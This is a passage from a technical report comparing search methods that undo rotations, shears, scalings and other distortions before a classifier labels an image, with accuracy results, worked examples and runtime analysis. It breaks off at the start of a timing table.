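A correction in stages makes an assumption about algebra that a search over rotation alone does not need. Schmidt and Stober prove that removing the transformations one at a time is justified if they commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. Suppose that A and B commute and the input is A·B·x, so that B came first and A second. Undoing B gives

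B^(-1)·A·B·x = A·B^(-1)·B·x = A·x.

B comes off cleanly although A is still in the way, and the next level faces A alone.

Scaling by the same factor in both directions commutes with every other matrix. Rotation and shearing do not commute with each other. Take a quarter turn R and a shear H:

```
R = | 0  -1 |     H = | 1   1 |
    | 1   0 |         | 0   1 |

RH = | 0  -1 |    HR = | 1  -1 |
     | 1   1 |         | 1   0 |
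```

The product RH shears and then rotates, sending the point (1, 0) to (0, 1), while HR rotates and then shears, sending it to (1, 1).

The search copes with one of these two distortions. If the picture underwent RH, undoing the quarter turn leaves R^(-1)·R·H = H, an ordinary sideways shear, which the shear level can remove. Nothing goes wrong even though R and H do not commute, because the levels undo the distortions in the reverse of the order in which they happened. If the picture underwent HR, undoing the quarter turn leaves

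```
R^(-1)HR = |  1   0 |
           | -1   1 |
```

This matrix slides columns up and down instead of sliding rows sideways, and a level that offers only sideways shears cannot remove it.

A different angle at the first level would not make the search succeed if the scaling level changes width and height by the same factor. HR leaves areas unchanged, so the scaling factor would have to be 1, but HR also stretches a horizontal edge to √2 times its length, so the factor would have to be √2. With separate factors for width and height there is a solution, since HR equals a shear of −1/2, then a stretch by √2 across and 1/√2 down, then a rotation of 45 degrees. The search would then have to choose 45 degrees at the first level, although the actual turn was 90, while the picture was still squashed and slanted.

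The trouble is much smaller at small angles. For a turn of 10 degrees followed by a shear of 0.3, undoing the turn leaves

```
|  1.05   0.29 |
| -0.01   0.95 |
```

which is close to a plain sideways shear of 0.3, with about 5% of stretching left over. A classifier will probably tolerate that. So the theorem's condition matters most when inputs can arrive at any angle, which is also when the search has most to offer.

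Kim and colleagues note that affine transformations do not commute in general, so the theorem does not cover the general problem. Lindner and colleagues describe such searches as very sensitive to the order of the levels. Running through the levels more than once could repair early mistakes. Lindner and colleagues compared this with a single pass, using single-hypothesis coordinate descent and a budget of 60 evaluations per image. Accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points on each of four datasets, probably because every extra pass under a fixed budget leaves fewer values to try at each level.

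Even if the transformations commuted, so that the program could always undo the rotation first, it would still have to identify the right rotation from the score of an image that has the wrong size and slant.

### Digits, clothes and traffic signs

Schmidt and Stober tested the three-level search in 25 runs on pictures with random affine distortions. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the classifiers had no training on distorted pictures. The last column below gives the net fall in errors.

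| Test pictures | Classifier alone (%) | With the search (%) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST without the 9s | 50.15 | 88.89 | 78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25.91 | 38.47 | 17% |
| GTSRB | 32.01 | 66.44 | 51% |

Gains this large over 25 runs are not due to chance, but they vary widely between datasets. Results are weakest on clothing, where the classifier still mislabels more than three in five images after the search. One likely reason is that clothes lying on their side produce a false minimum, which the curvature score only sometimes rejects.

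Leaving the 9s out of the MNIST test is fair for measuring how well the search undoes distortions, but it makes the result a poor guide to a real task in which both 6s and 9s occur. Each of these digits makes up about a tenth of MNIST. A classifier that could not tell a 6 from an upside-down 9 would get about half of them wrong, which could lower accuracy on the full set of ten digits by up to ten percentage points. Traffic signs have a similar ambiguity, since the white arrow on a blue disc means "keep right", "keep left" or "ahead only" depending on where it points.

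The comparison also included spatial transformers, which are networks with a built-in module that predicts a transformation from the picture and applies it before the rest of the network classifies the result. They need only one pass. According to Schmidt and Stober, the search outperformed its baselines in all zero-shot tests. This is not very surprising for the spatial transformers, because the module learns from the training pictures and has little chance to learn to straighten pictures if those are all upright. The result shows that search is better than a learned correction when no distorted training pictures are available. This changes when such pictures are available. In Lindner and colleagues' tests, which used different distortions, an ordinary network trained on distorted digits reached 98.7% on distorted MNIST.

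In Kim and colleagues' comparison of search methods, the tree search with the classifier's own energy gained only 11.7 points on distorted digits, against 38.7 here. The two experiments used different networks, and Kim and colleagues scored candidates with plain logit energy and included shifts, which none of the tree's three levels covers. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap, so the smaller gain does not mean the larger one is wrong, but it does suggest that the large gain on MNIST depends on the details of the set-up.

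Kim and colleagues also used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how closely the set of corrected digits resembled the training digits. A lower distance means the sets are more similar. With the same energy, the distance was 9.90 after the tree search and 5.05 after their own diffusion-based search, so the tree search left more of the distortion in place. They list no tree search result for changes of perspective, as when a camera views a page at a slant, because the tree search is specific to affine transformations.

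### Rotated objects in photographs

The largest images in Schmidt and Stober's tests come from SI-Score, the benchmark of ImageNet objects pasted onto new backgrounds. The search raised the vision transformer's accuracy on the rotated objects by 10.2 points. It also raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, from 42.4% to 54.7%. Since two such different designs gained so much, the benefit is unlikely to be specific to one network.

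These results provide little evidence about the tree, however, because undoing a pure rotation takes only one level. There are no early mistakes that keeping a second hypothesis could help correct, and the order of the levels cannot matter, so the gain comes from how the rotations are scored.

It is harder to tell which part of the scoring produces the gain. Plain logit energy gained only 0.3 points on the same pictures with a ResNet-50. Either dropout averaging, smoothing and curvature make a great difference, or the ResNet-50's energy is unusually misleading. The results cannot separate these explanations, because Lindner and colleagues list plain logit energy only for the ResNet-50 and Schmidt and Stober's method only for the vision transformer.

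They also collected other results for the vision transformer on these pictures. An augmentation baseline from Schmidt and Stober's paper reached 41.0%. Fine-tuning the network to rely on the foreground object instead of the background reached 44.8%, or 46.2% in a second variant. The search reached 49.0%, beating all of these without changing the network. But averaging the predictions over 16 rotations, without trying to find the right one, reached 49.5%.

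### Shifts, zooms and the wrong subject

Another part of SI-Score places the objects at different positions in the frame. Here the search lowered the vision transformer's accuracy from 33.3% to 29.7%, so the statement that the search outperformed its baselines in every zero-shot test cannot apply to this one.

This happens because a search allowed to shift and zoom can settle on the background. Rotating a picture about its centre keeps most of its contents in view, so every candidate still shows the object. A shift can push the object out of the frame, and a zoom can fill the frame with something else. In one of Schmidt and Stober's examples, the object is a pizza and the background is a lakeside, both of which are ImageNet classes. A candidate that loses the pizza is an ordinary photograph of a lake, which is a more typical input for the classifier than a pizza floating in front of one.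 The search then returns "lakeside", and confidence in that label is justified because the selected candidate does show a lakeside.

A wider or finer search would not help here, because the wrong candidate has the lowest score and a more thorough search is more likely to find it. In the example of the 7, the correct candidate had the lowest score, and the risk was that the search would miss it. Keeping a second hypothesis does not help either, because the program may well keep "pizza" until the last level and still choose the lake.

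Canonicalization assumes that all the candidates are versions of the same thing. Shifting a picture of fixed size violates this assumption, because shifting back does not restore the pixels that left the frame. Tight limits on shifting and zooming would keep the object in view but would also leave an object near the edge uncorrected. Lindner and colleagues suggest that future methods might canonicalize individual objects or parts instead of the whole frame. A program would then have to locate the object before searching for the right version of it.

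## Other ways to search the same transformations

Inverse Transformation Search corrects one kind of distortion at a time, and it can discard the correct angle before trying any shears. Most alternatives treat the whole correction as one point in a space of settings and search that space for the lowest score. For images, Lindner and colleagues search a five-dimensional space: an angle, two scaling factors and two shear factors. A grid works badly in five dimensions because even three values per setting make 3⁵ = 243 candidates, with the angles still 120 degrees apart.

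### Random points and gradient steps

Random search picks N points within fixed limits, applies the correction each point describes, scores the results and keeps the one with the lowest score. N is the only number to tune. Lindner and colleagues use Sobol points, which fill a space more evenly than independent random draws. In one dimension, the sequence starts with 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4 and then moves to the odd eighths, so new points fall into the gaps. In five dimensions, the points still cover each setting evenly, so 60 Sobol points include 60 different angles, whereas a grid of 2⁵ = 32 candidates includes two.

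Whether 60 points are enough depends on how exact the correction has to be. Suppose the classifier succeeds whenever each of the five settings falls within an interval that covers half its range. Then 1/32 of the space works, and 60 independent random points have an 85% chance of hitting it at least once. If the interval covers only 30% of each range, the chance drops to 14%.

Local refinement makes use of near misses by taking the best few random points and moving each of them downhill. The score depends on the pixels and the pixels depend on the settings, so one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the score in all five directions at once. Lindner and colleagues take the steps with Adam, a standard gradient method that adjusts the step length for each setting separately. They count a forward pass as one evaluation, and a forward pass with a backward pass as two. In one of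 their configurations, the program scores 46 Sobol points and refines the best two for three steps each. This takes 46 + 2 × 3 × 2 = 58 evaluations, and scoring the two end points brings the total to 60.

Multi-start gradient descent runs from several random starting points, without sampling widely first. Sixty evaluations allow 30 steps, for example six steps from each of five starts. Each run ends in a nearby local minimum, and scores taken from a network have many of these. Random search can sample both an image and its mirror image, but a gradient descent run cannot get from one to the other, because no series of small rotations, stretches and shears produces a reflection.

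### Annealing, coordinate descent and Bayesian optimisation

Simulated annealing can escape shallow dips in the score. The program proposes a random nearby point and moves there if the score is lower. If the score is higher by Δ, the usual rule is to move anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. With Δ = 0.5, the program accepts the worse point 61% of the time at T = 1, but less than 1% of the time at T = 0.1, so the search wanders at first and settles later. Schmidt and Stober had suggested annealing for canonicalization without testing it. The method normally needs many steps in sequence, so Lindner and colleagues run several short searches in parallel.

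Coordinate descent works like the tree search with a single hypothesis, adjusting one setting at a time. With 60 evaluations and five settings, one pass can try 12 values of each. A weighted version uses more of the evaluations on the first setting, the angle. Another variant spaces the values evenly and shifts them all by the same random offset.

Bayesian optimisation spends more effort on deciding where to look next. Singhal and colleagues use it in FoCal when there are too many transformations to try them all. After each evaluation, the program fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far. This is a statistical model that predicts the score at every untried point, together with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the points already tried. The program then evaluates the point with the highest expected improvement. If the best score so far is E_best, and the model predicts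 a mean μ and a standard deviation σ at some point, the expected improvement there is

EI = (E_best − μ) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (E_best − μ)/σ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. Suppose E_best = −7. A point near the current best has a predicted score of −7.2 with σ = 0.1, and a point in an unexplored region has a predicted score of −6 with σ = 2. The expected improvements are 0.20 and 0.40, so the program tries the unexplored point, although its predicted score is worse.

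Singhal and colleagues report that Bayesian optimisation typically finds good solutions in 50 to 100 evaluations. Searching over two colour settings, FoCal raised CLIP's accuracy on colour-shifted photographs by 9.9 points on average and by nearly 15 for the larger shifts. Singhal and colleagues also used the search to control a camera in eight virtual 3D scenes, with three settings for position and three for direction, over 150 iterations. It usually settled on a prominent object seen from a normal angle, though they say the process is not yet fully reliable. Neither experiment shows how much Bayesian optimisation contributes, because neither compares it with a simpler search using the same score.

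### Sixty evaluations for every method

Lindner and colleagues ran such a comparison for the other methods and left Bayesian optimisation for future work. Each method had 60 evaluations per input and 30 rounds of tuning per dataset. Because a search might suit one score better than others, they averaged accuracy over three: logit energy, the distance to the nearest stored example of the predicted class, and a network trained to predict whether the classifier would be right. The images had been rotated by any angle, sheared by up to 0.5 and scaled by between 1/1.8 and 1.8. The 3D point clouds of ModelNet10 had only been rotated. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, under the paper's column headings.

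| Search method | MNIST | EMNIST | ModelNet10 | TU Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with refinement | 59.9 | 88.0 | 41.9 | – |
| Random search | 57.4 | 87.0 | 40.3 | 21.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 56.3 | 85.0 | 40.2 | 21.3 |
| Multi-start gradient descent | 54.0 | 85.6 | 39.6 | – |
| Tree search | 55.7 | 83.6 | 39.2 | 25.3 |
| Weighted coordinate descent, evenly spaced | 57.0 | 83.0 | 40.2 | 28.7 |
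| Weighted coordinate descent | 56.0 | 82.6 | 38.4 | 26.1 |
| Coordinate descent | 52.2 | 80.2 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Coordinate descent, one pass | 52.2 | 80.1 | 36.0 | 24.5 |

The MNIST and EMNIST headings are almost certainly swapped. Refined random search reaches 88.0% under EMNIST, but elsewhere in the paper an equivariant network trained on distorted characters reaches only 83.9% on distorted EMNIST. The best figure under MNIST is 59.9%, although the same search with a good score reaches 89.8% on distorted MNIST. The swap hardly affects the comparison of methods, since the best two and the worst two are the same in both columns.

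Even with the headings corrected, these figures are not comparable with the paper's headline accuracies. For the headline results, Lindner and colleagues used refined random search with the best untrained score for each dataset, after tuning it, whereas the averages here mix weak and strong scores. On ModelNet10 the headline figure is 59.6%, far above the 41.9% in the table. On EMNIST it is 56.1%, slightly below the 59.9% that probably belongs to that dataset, presumably because the trained score raises the average.

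Random search beats the tree search in three of the four columns, by 1.1 to 3.4 points, and refinement adds another 1.0 to 2.5. These differences are well outside the reported margins of error, which are at most half a point, but small next to the effect of the score, which was worth 12.4 points on the rotated objects of SI-Score. Schmidt and Stober co-wrote the comparison, so it is unlikely to be biased against their own tree search. But it covers only how the tree search moves through the settings, and leaves out the dropout averaging, smoothing and curvature they originally used to score candidates.

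The test also made the task easier for all the methods, because they searched the same ranges from which Lindner and colleagues had drawn the distortions. A user would have to guess those ranges. If the guess is too wide, random search does worse because the same 60 points are spread more thinly.

TU Berlin, the sketch dataset, is the exception. Evenly spaced, weighted coordinate descent reached 28.7% there and the tree search 25.3%, against 21.1% for random search. Lindner and colleagues left out both gradient methods because the sketch classifier reads a drawing as a sequence of pen movements, which makes backward passes require a lot of computation. They suggest that correcting the settings in a fixed order may steer the search towards candidates that the classifier gets right. The scores also worked worst on this dataset. If the lowest score often belongs to a wrong candidate, finding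 it more reliably gives a search no advantage, and a bias that happens to lead to correct candidates can help more.

### Searching a continuous group

Fixed limits are one way to make the space of transformations manageable. Another is to use its geometry. A Lie group is a group whose members vary smoothly, such as all rotations or all affine transformations. Its Lie algebra is the flat space of infinitesimally small transformations, and a function called the exponential map turns any point of that flat space into a member of the group. For rotations of a picture, the algebra consists of the multiples of one matrix:

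```
exp | 0  -θ |  =  | cos θ  -sin θ |
    | θ   0 |     | sin θ   cos θ |
```

The exponential map keeps every step inside the group. Without it, a program might try to rotate a picture slightly by adding 0.1 times the matrix to the identity. The result rotates the picture by about 6 degrees but also enlarges it by 0.5%, and ten such steps enlarge it by 5%. The exponential map rotates the picture without changing its size. For scaling, the map is the ordinary exponential function, so no step can produce a zero or negative scale factor.

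*Lie Algebra Canonicalization* uses this to run gradient descent on the score over unbounded groups. Because the search range has no limits, the method needs a condition on the score: for every level r, the score must exceed r outside some closed, bounded region of the space. This keeps the search from drifting toward a minimum infinitely far out. A classifier's logit energy probably fails this condition, as the experiments with extreme scalings and shears suggested.

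Gradient descent still gets stuck in small dips. Kim and colleagues deal with them by following the slope of a blurred version of the score, and they reduce the blur as the search goes on. Their diffusion sampler starts from a random transformation and repeats three steps:

1. It perturbs the current guess with several random transformations, which are large at the start of the run and small at the end, and scores the picture under each.
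2. It averages the slopes at these perturbed guesses, giving each a weight proportional to e^(−E), apart from a correction for volume. Scores of −6, −5 and −3 receive weights of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%.
3. It moves the guess in the average direction, adds some random noise, and uses the exponential map to stay in the group.

When the perturbations are large, a narrow dip affects few of them and hardly changes the average. Kim and colleagues find that ten or fewer perturbations per step are usually enough. But each perturbation needs a forward and a backward pass, so ten perturbations over only ten steps would take 200 evaluations, as Lindner and colleagues count them.

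In an artificial test on rotations of ten-dimensional space, which have 45 parameters, the diffusion sampler needed 100 steps, while Kim and colleagues ran Langevin sampling for 100,000. These counts overstate the saving, because the diffusion sampler used 100 perturbations at every step, or 10,000 in total, and Kim and colleagues had made the Langevin run long to ensure it converged.

Kim and colleagues tested the diffusion sampler on affine distortions, where it was the most accurate of five methods, and on changes of perspective, which form a group with eight parameters. On its own, the classifier correctly labelled 87.95% of the digits distorted by perspective changes.

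| Search method | Accuracy with autoencoder score (%) | Accuracy with logit energy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion sampling | 97.43 | 89.84 |
| Gradient descent on the Lie group | 97.39 | 85.93 |
| Langevin sampling | 93.75 | 88.25 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 89.69 | 86.45 |

Plain gradient descent does as well as diffusion sampling when the score comes from the autoencoder, except on the severely distorted affine digits, where diffusion sampling beat it by 2.6 points. When the score is logit energy, the classifier performs worse with gradient descent or Bayesian optimisation than it does with no search. The blurring in diffusion sampling seems to matter most when the score is rough, but it also helps when the distortion is severe.

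Networks with built-in equivariance to the two groups reached 95.08% on affine distortions and 95.71% on perspective distortions. Diffusion sampling with the autoencoder's score did better by 1.9 points on affine and 1.7 points on perspective.

Kim and colleagues also applied these methods outside image recognition, to networks that predict how heat spreads along a line. They tested inputs that symmetries of the heat equation had moved outside the training range. The prediction error fell from 0.690 to 0.043 with diffusion sampling and to 0.066 with gradient descent, but rose to 1.948 with Bayesian optimisation. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, all three methods reduced the error from 0.867 to about 0.2. Kim and colleagues conjecture that Bayesian optimisation did better there because part of that equation's symmetry group is a flat plane, which is a more natural fit for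 the method's statistical model.

These results appear to conflict with those of Lindner and colleagues, who found that random search beat gradient descent. But the two groups used different scores, and Kim and colleagues' accuracy tables do not list the number of evaluations each method used. Neither group tested both random search and diffusion sampling, so it is still unknown which method makes better use of a fixed budget.

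### Learning which correction to apply next

All the searches so far start over with each input. In *DC4L*, Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023) instead train a program in advance to choose corrections. They treat recovery from distribution shift as a Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Each action earns a reward, and they use reinforcement learning to search for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much total reward as possible.

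The state is the average brightness, standard deviation and entropy of a batch of pictures. The policy has eight actions, of which four remove noise, three adjust local contrast, and one does nothing. The policy can apply up to five in a row. Most of these operations discard information and have no inverse, so they do not form a group, and the guarantee that canonicalization offers for an orbit does not apply.

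The reward is higher when the corrected batch is closer to clean pictures from the training distribution. Lin and colleagues measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the members of one set must move to turn it into the other. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and the numbers 2, 3 and 7, the best pairing moves them by 1, 1 and 4, so the distance is 2. Before measuring this distance for pictures, the program converts each picture to grey and compresses it to 5,000 numbers. The reward also includes a penalty meant to discourage excessive changes.

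A single picture gives little information about a distribution, so the method corrects whole batches, for instance 1,000 pictures at a time. Lin and colleagues assume that a shift lasts for a while, as when snow falls in front of a camera. The method suits that case but not a pile of scanned pages, each tilted at a different angle.

Two parts need training, but the classifier is unchanged. The policy is a small network trained on about 1,600 practice runs with images that had artificial noise or altered brightness. A decision tree is trained to recognise batches for which the Wasserstein distance is a poor guide to accuracy, so that the program can leave them unchanged. After this training, choosing the corrections takes no passes through the classifier.

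Lin and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For a ResNet-50 trained without data augmentation, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 42.8% on shot noise, the grain that appears in dim light, and by 12 to 13 points on three other kinds of noise. The gains were concentrated on these four corruptions because the program had four ways to remove noise and none to sharpen a blurred picture. Across all 19 corruptions, accuracy rose on seven, did not change on nine and fell slightly on three, for an average gain of 2.8 points. The program also left foggy pictures alone because its stopping rules ended the sequence too early, although one of its contrast adjustments would have gained 4.15 points on a classifier trained with augmentation.

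The policy transferred partly to new conditions. On pairs of corruptions applied together, the largest gain was 9.8 points. On CIFAR-100-C, a similar benchmark with smaller pictures, Lin and colleagues retrained only the decision tree and gained up to 8.25 points, but one classifier lost 3.6 points on impulse noise. They attribute this loss to the decision tree, which wrongly let the policy act on those pictures.

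*Automated Image Data Preprocessing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) learned corrections before *DC4L* did. It distorted each test picture with a probability of one half, using a random chain of transformations. On MNIST, a plain classifier reached 74.4% and the version with reinforcement learning reached 97.7%. On CIFAR, the figures were 51.0% and 70.1%.

### Monte Carlo tree search over crops

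A learned policy commits to one action at a time, whereas Monte Carlo tree search can try several sequences and return to an earlier choice when later results are poor. *DyFo* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this search to decide which part of a photograph a vision-language model should look at. These models answer questions about pictures in words, and they often overlook small objects in large scenes.

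Each node of the tree is a region of the photograph together with a short text that describes what to look for. One action narrows the region to something relevant to the question, with the help of a separate model that locates objects from a description. The other action widens the region again. At each node the search picks the action with the highest value of

Q + w · √(ln V / v),

where Q is the estimated reward of the action, V is the number of visits to the node, v is the number of visits to the child that the action leads to, and w sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose w = 0.5 and the search has visited a node ten times. An action with Q = 0.6 and eight visits gets 0.87, and one with Q = 0.4 and two visits gets 0.94, so the search tries the weaker action again.

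A region receives a reward only if its contents match its text, and larger regions receive larger rewards, which makes the search less likely to zoom in too far. The program adds these rewards to the estimates along the path. It doesn't use the classic algorithm's random playouts because it can evaluate every region directly. At the end, the model answers the question for each region in the tree, and the final answer is chosen by a vote weighted by the regions' rewards.

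Li and colleagues tested this on V* Bench, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photographs. The accuracy of one model, Qwen2-VL, rose from 72.3% to 81.2%, which is 17 more correct answers. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 48.7% to 59.2%. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present in a picture, most gains were between half a point and two points, though Qwen2-VL gained 6 to 8 points on pictures from one of the benchmark's three sources.

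It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the tree search, because the full method also adds the object-locating model and the vote. Li and colleagues compared search algorithms by the average number of steps each took to reach the region with the highest reward. Monte Carlo tree search took 3.20 steps, A* search 4.33, breadth-first search 5.65 and depth-first search 6.15. They give no accuracies for the alternatives, and they did not try random search or beam search.

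No one seems to have published a test in which Monte Carlo tree search undoes a transformation before an ordinary classifier labels the picture. The nearest example, *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), uses the search for the opposite purpose, to find changes to a picture that make a classifier fail. *Lost in Translation* chooses crops to make ordinary classifiers more robust, but it scores every crop and so doesn't need a tree search.

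Such a test would be worth running, since the algorithm might keep a correct angle that Inverse Transformation Search drops too early. But the algorithm needs to visit each angle repeatedly to estimate how good it is, and with 17 angles at the first level and a limit of 60 evaluations, each would get only three or four visits. Random search already tries complete corrections without using any evaluations to build a tree.

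## How runtime grows with width, depth and sampling

With 17 values per level, three hypotheses, three levels and 50 dropout passes per candidate, Inverse Transformation Search runs the classifier up to 5,950 times to label one picture. By comparison, Lindner and colleagues allowed each method 60 evaluations per picture.

### Counting candidates in the pruned tree

The first level has one starting point, the input itself, so the program scores n candidates there. Every later level starts from at most k hypotheses and tries n values from each, which makes kn candidates. Over d levels the total is

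N = n + (d − 1)kn,

and with M dropout passes per candidate the classifier runs M × N times. For n = 17, k = 3 and d = 3, N is 17 + 51 + 51 = 119. Fifty passes each make 5,950 forward passes, and ten make 1,190. For the slanted 7 in the earlier example, with n = 3 and k = 2, the formula gives 3 + 6 + 6 = 15, the number of candidates in its table.

These totals are upper limits, because keeping only one hypothesis per label can leave fewer than k hypotheses. If only one remains after each of the first two levels, N drops to 51 and the search requires 2,550 passes. The search therefore requires the most passes on images whose candidates get several different labels.

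An exhaustive grid has n^d candidates, which is 4,913 for three levels and about 1.42 million for five. The pruned tree has 119 and 221. Pruning removes 98% of the candidates at three levels, but with 50 dropout passes per candidate the tree needs 5,950 passes, more than the 4,913 of a grid with one pass per candidate. The grid also avoids the tree's risk of discarding the right angle before trying the right shear. With ten dropout passes per candidate, the tree needs about a quarter as many passes as that grid. At five levels the grid is impractical, since with one pass per candidate it needs 128 times as many passes as the tree with 50.

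The next table shows the effect of doubling one setting at a time. Its last column counts the passes that run one after another in Schmidt and Stober's code, which runs only candidates from the same level together.

| Setting | Candidates | Total passes | Change in total | Passes in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 17, k = 3, d = 3, M = 50 | 119 | 5,950 | – | 150 |
| n doubled to 34 | 238 | 11,900 | × 2.00 | 150 |
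| k doubled to 6 | 221 | 11,050 | × 1.86 | 150 |
| d doubled to 6 | 272 | 13,600 | × 2.29 | 300 |
| M doubled to 100 | 119 | 11,900 | × 2.00 | 300 |

Doubling the depth more than doubles the work, because the first level has one starting point and each added level has three. Depth also had the largest effect on running time when Schmidt and Stober timed their program. The number of passes alone does not explain this, since doubling M adds as many passes as doubling d in the last column. A likely reason is that each added level handles three times as many candidates as the first, which takes longer unless the processor has spare capacity.

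### A bound that grows too fast

Schmidt and Stober give the running time as O(M·k^d), meaning that it grows no faster than M × k^d, apart from a constant factor. This formula fits a different tree, in which every node keeps its own k best children. That tree has k hypotheses after the first level, k² after the second and k³ after the third, so the number of candidates is

n(1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1)) = n(k^d − 1)/(k − 1).

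Inverse Transformation Search instead keeps k hypotheses per level across the whole tree. The difference is modest at three levels and large at six.

| Quantity, with n = 17 and k = 3 | Three levels | Six levels | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates, k hypotheses kept per level | 119 | 272 | × 2.3 |
| Candidates, k children kept per node | 221 | 6,188 | × 28 |
| k^d | 27 | 729 | × 27 |

With two or more hypotheses, the k^d bound holds but is very loose, because the number of passes grows only linearly in d. With one hypothesis the bound is false, because k^d equals 1 at every depth while the real count is n × d. A user who relied on the bound with k = 3 would expect six levels to take 27 times as long as three levels, and might give up on a deeper search that takes only 2.3 times as many passes.

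Lindner and colleagues, including Schmidt and Stober, give a cost that is linear in depth. In this report's notation, it is n × k × d, or 153 candidates in the example. This is higher than the exact count of 119 because it assumes k starting points at the first level instead of one. The formula omits M because they ran the tree search without dropout.

With a small budget, a tree search can try only a few values per setting. If each of five settings has its own level, the exact formula for a limit of 60 evaluations gives n(1 + 4k) ≤ 60, where n is the number of values per setting and k is the number of hypotheses kept. One hypothesis allows 12 values per setting, two allow six, and three allow only four, which puts the angles 90 degrees apart. Keeping a second or third hypothesis protects against early mistakes, but under a fixed budget it also makes the grid coarser, so the search may not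 try any angle close to the right one.

### Rounds of evaluation

Latency depends less on the total number of evaluations than on the number of rounds. A round is a set of evaluations that can run in parallel, and each round uses the results of the previous one. Random search takes one round because the program can choose all its points in advance. Tree search to depth d takes d rounds because the program must know which hypotheses survive before it transforms them further.

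In the table below, each candidate gets one pass, and a forward pass plus a backward pass counts as two evaluations but one round. N₀ is the number of initial random points, r the number of points refined, R the number of separate runs, s the number of steps per run, and c the number of times coordinate descent goes through all the settings.

| Search method | Evaluations | Example | Rounds in the example |
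|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive grid | n^d | 17³ = 4,913 | 1 |
| Random search | N | 60 | 1 |
| Random search with refinement | N₀ + 2rs + r | 46 + 12 + 2 = 60 | 5 |
| Multi-start gradient descent | 2Rs | 2 × 5 × 6 = 60 | 6 |
| Simulated annealing | Rs | 20 × 24 = 480 | 24 |
| Coordinate descent | ndc | 12 × 5 × 1 = 60 | 5 |
| Tree search | n + (d − 1)kn | 17 + 51 + 51 = 119 | 3 |
| Bayesian optimisation | initial points + iterations | 15 + 20 = 35 | 21 |

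Dropout need not add more sequential rounds. Suppose a graphics processor can handle 128 images at once and takes about the same time for any batch up to that size. Each of the 150 sequential passes in Schmidt and Stober's code then uses at most 51 of the 128 places. If the program instead batched a copy of each candidate for every dropout pass, the first level would have 850 copies and fill seven batches, and the other two would have 2,550 copies and fill 20 batches each. The search would then run 47 sequential batches instead of 150, with the same total work.

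When many pictures are waiting, the order of the rounds matters much less, because the program can fill each batch with candidates from different pictures. Lindner and colleagues measured this case on an RTX 5080, a consumer graphics card, with batches of 128 pictures (16 for the 3D point clouds of ModelNet10). Every method had a budget of 60 evaluations per input. The times are in seconds per batch.

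| Search method | MNIST | EMNIST | ModelNet10 | TU Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Random search with refinement | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.55 | – |
| Multi-start gradient descent | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.49 | – |
| Tree search | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Weighted coordinate descent, evenly spaced | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

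The tree search took between 13% and 31% longer than random search for the same number of evaluations. This overhead from working in stages is small, but it was measured with full batches. A robot that has to label one picture at a time cannot process other pictures between levels of the search, so its overhead would probably be larger.

The same measurements suggest that counting a forward pass with a backward pass as two evaluations is reasonable on average. Gradient descent ran 30 such pairs in place of random search's 60 forward passes. On the two sets of characters, it took 18% longer than random search, so a pair took about as long as 2.4 forward passes. On ModelNet10, it took slightly less time than random search, and a pair took about as long as 1.8 forward passes.

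These times also give a rough idea of how long the full tree would take with dropout. A search with 60 evaluations took 0.89 milliseconds per MNIST digit, or about 15 microseconds per evaluation. At that rate the tree would take about 88 milliseconds per digit with 50 dropout passes and 18 milliseconds with ten. The three-level grid would take 73 milliseconds with one pass per candidate and 3.6 seconds with 50. An evaluation took about 0.6 milliseconds with the point-cloud classifier, 40 times as long, so the 5,950 evaluations in the tree with 50 passes would take more than 3.5 seconds.

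### Searches guided by large models

When a second model supplies the score, the number of candidates says little about the work until one knows what each candidate requires. Singhal and colleagues put the total for FoCal at

N × (C_transform + C_energy + C_inference),

which are the costs of making a candidate, scoring it and classifying it. They note that only the winner needs to go through the classifier, so this is an upper limit.

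Searching over eight rotations, with CLIP as the classifier and five diffusion steps per candidate, takes an estimated 56 times the work of classifying the picture once. Averaging the predictions over the same rotations takes about 8 times. The figure of 56 follows if each candidate needs one CLIP pass for its score, five diffusion steps and another CLIP pass for its label, all taking equal work (8 × 7 = 56). If the same CLIP model does the scoring and the labelling, the second pass is unnecessary and the total falls to 48.

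However, a diffusion step takes more computation than a CLIP pass. The operation counts that Singhal and colleagues list for their experiments imply about 0.33 trillion arithmetic operations per CLIP pass and about 0.44 trillion per diffusion step. With these figures, the search takes 61 times the computation of one classification, so their estimate of 56 is close enough.

The main classification results for rotation used no diffusion steps, and the search took 2.6 trillion operations per picture, the same as averaging over eight rotations with CLIP. This is eight times the work of classifying the picture once only if the classifier is as large as the CLIP model that scores the rotations. A ResNet-50, which was also tested, needs roughly 0.008 trillion operations per picture, so choosing its input with eight CLIP passes multiplies the work by about 300.

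The table gives the running times for several of their experiments. They ran these on an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018, except for the 3D viewpoint experiments, which they ran on a much faster RTX 6000 Ada. They had not optimised the code for speed.

| Task | Candidates | Diffusion steps per candidate | Operations (trillions) | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, classification | 8 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.47 |
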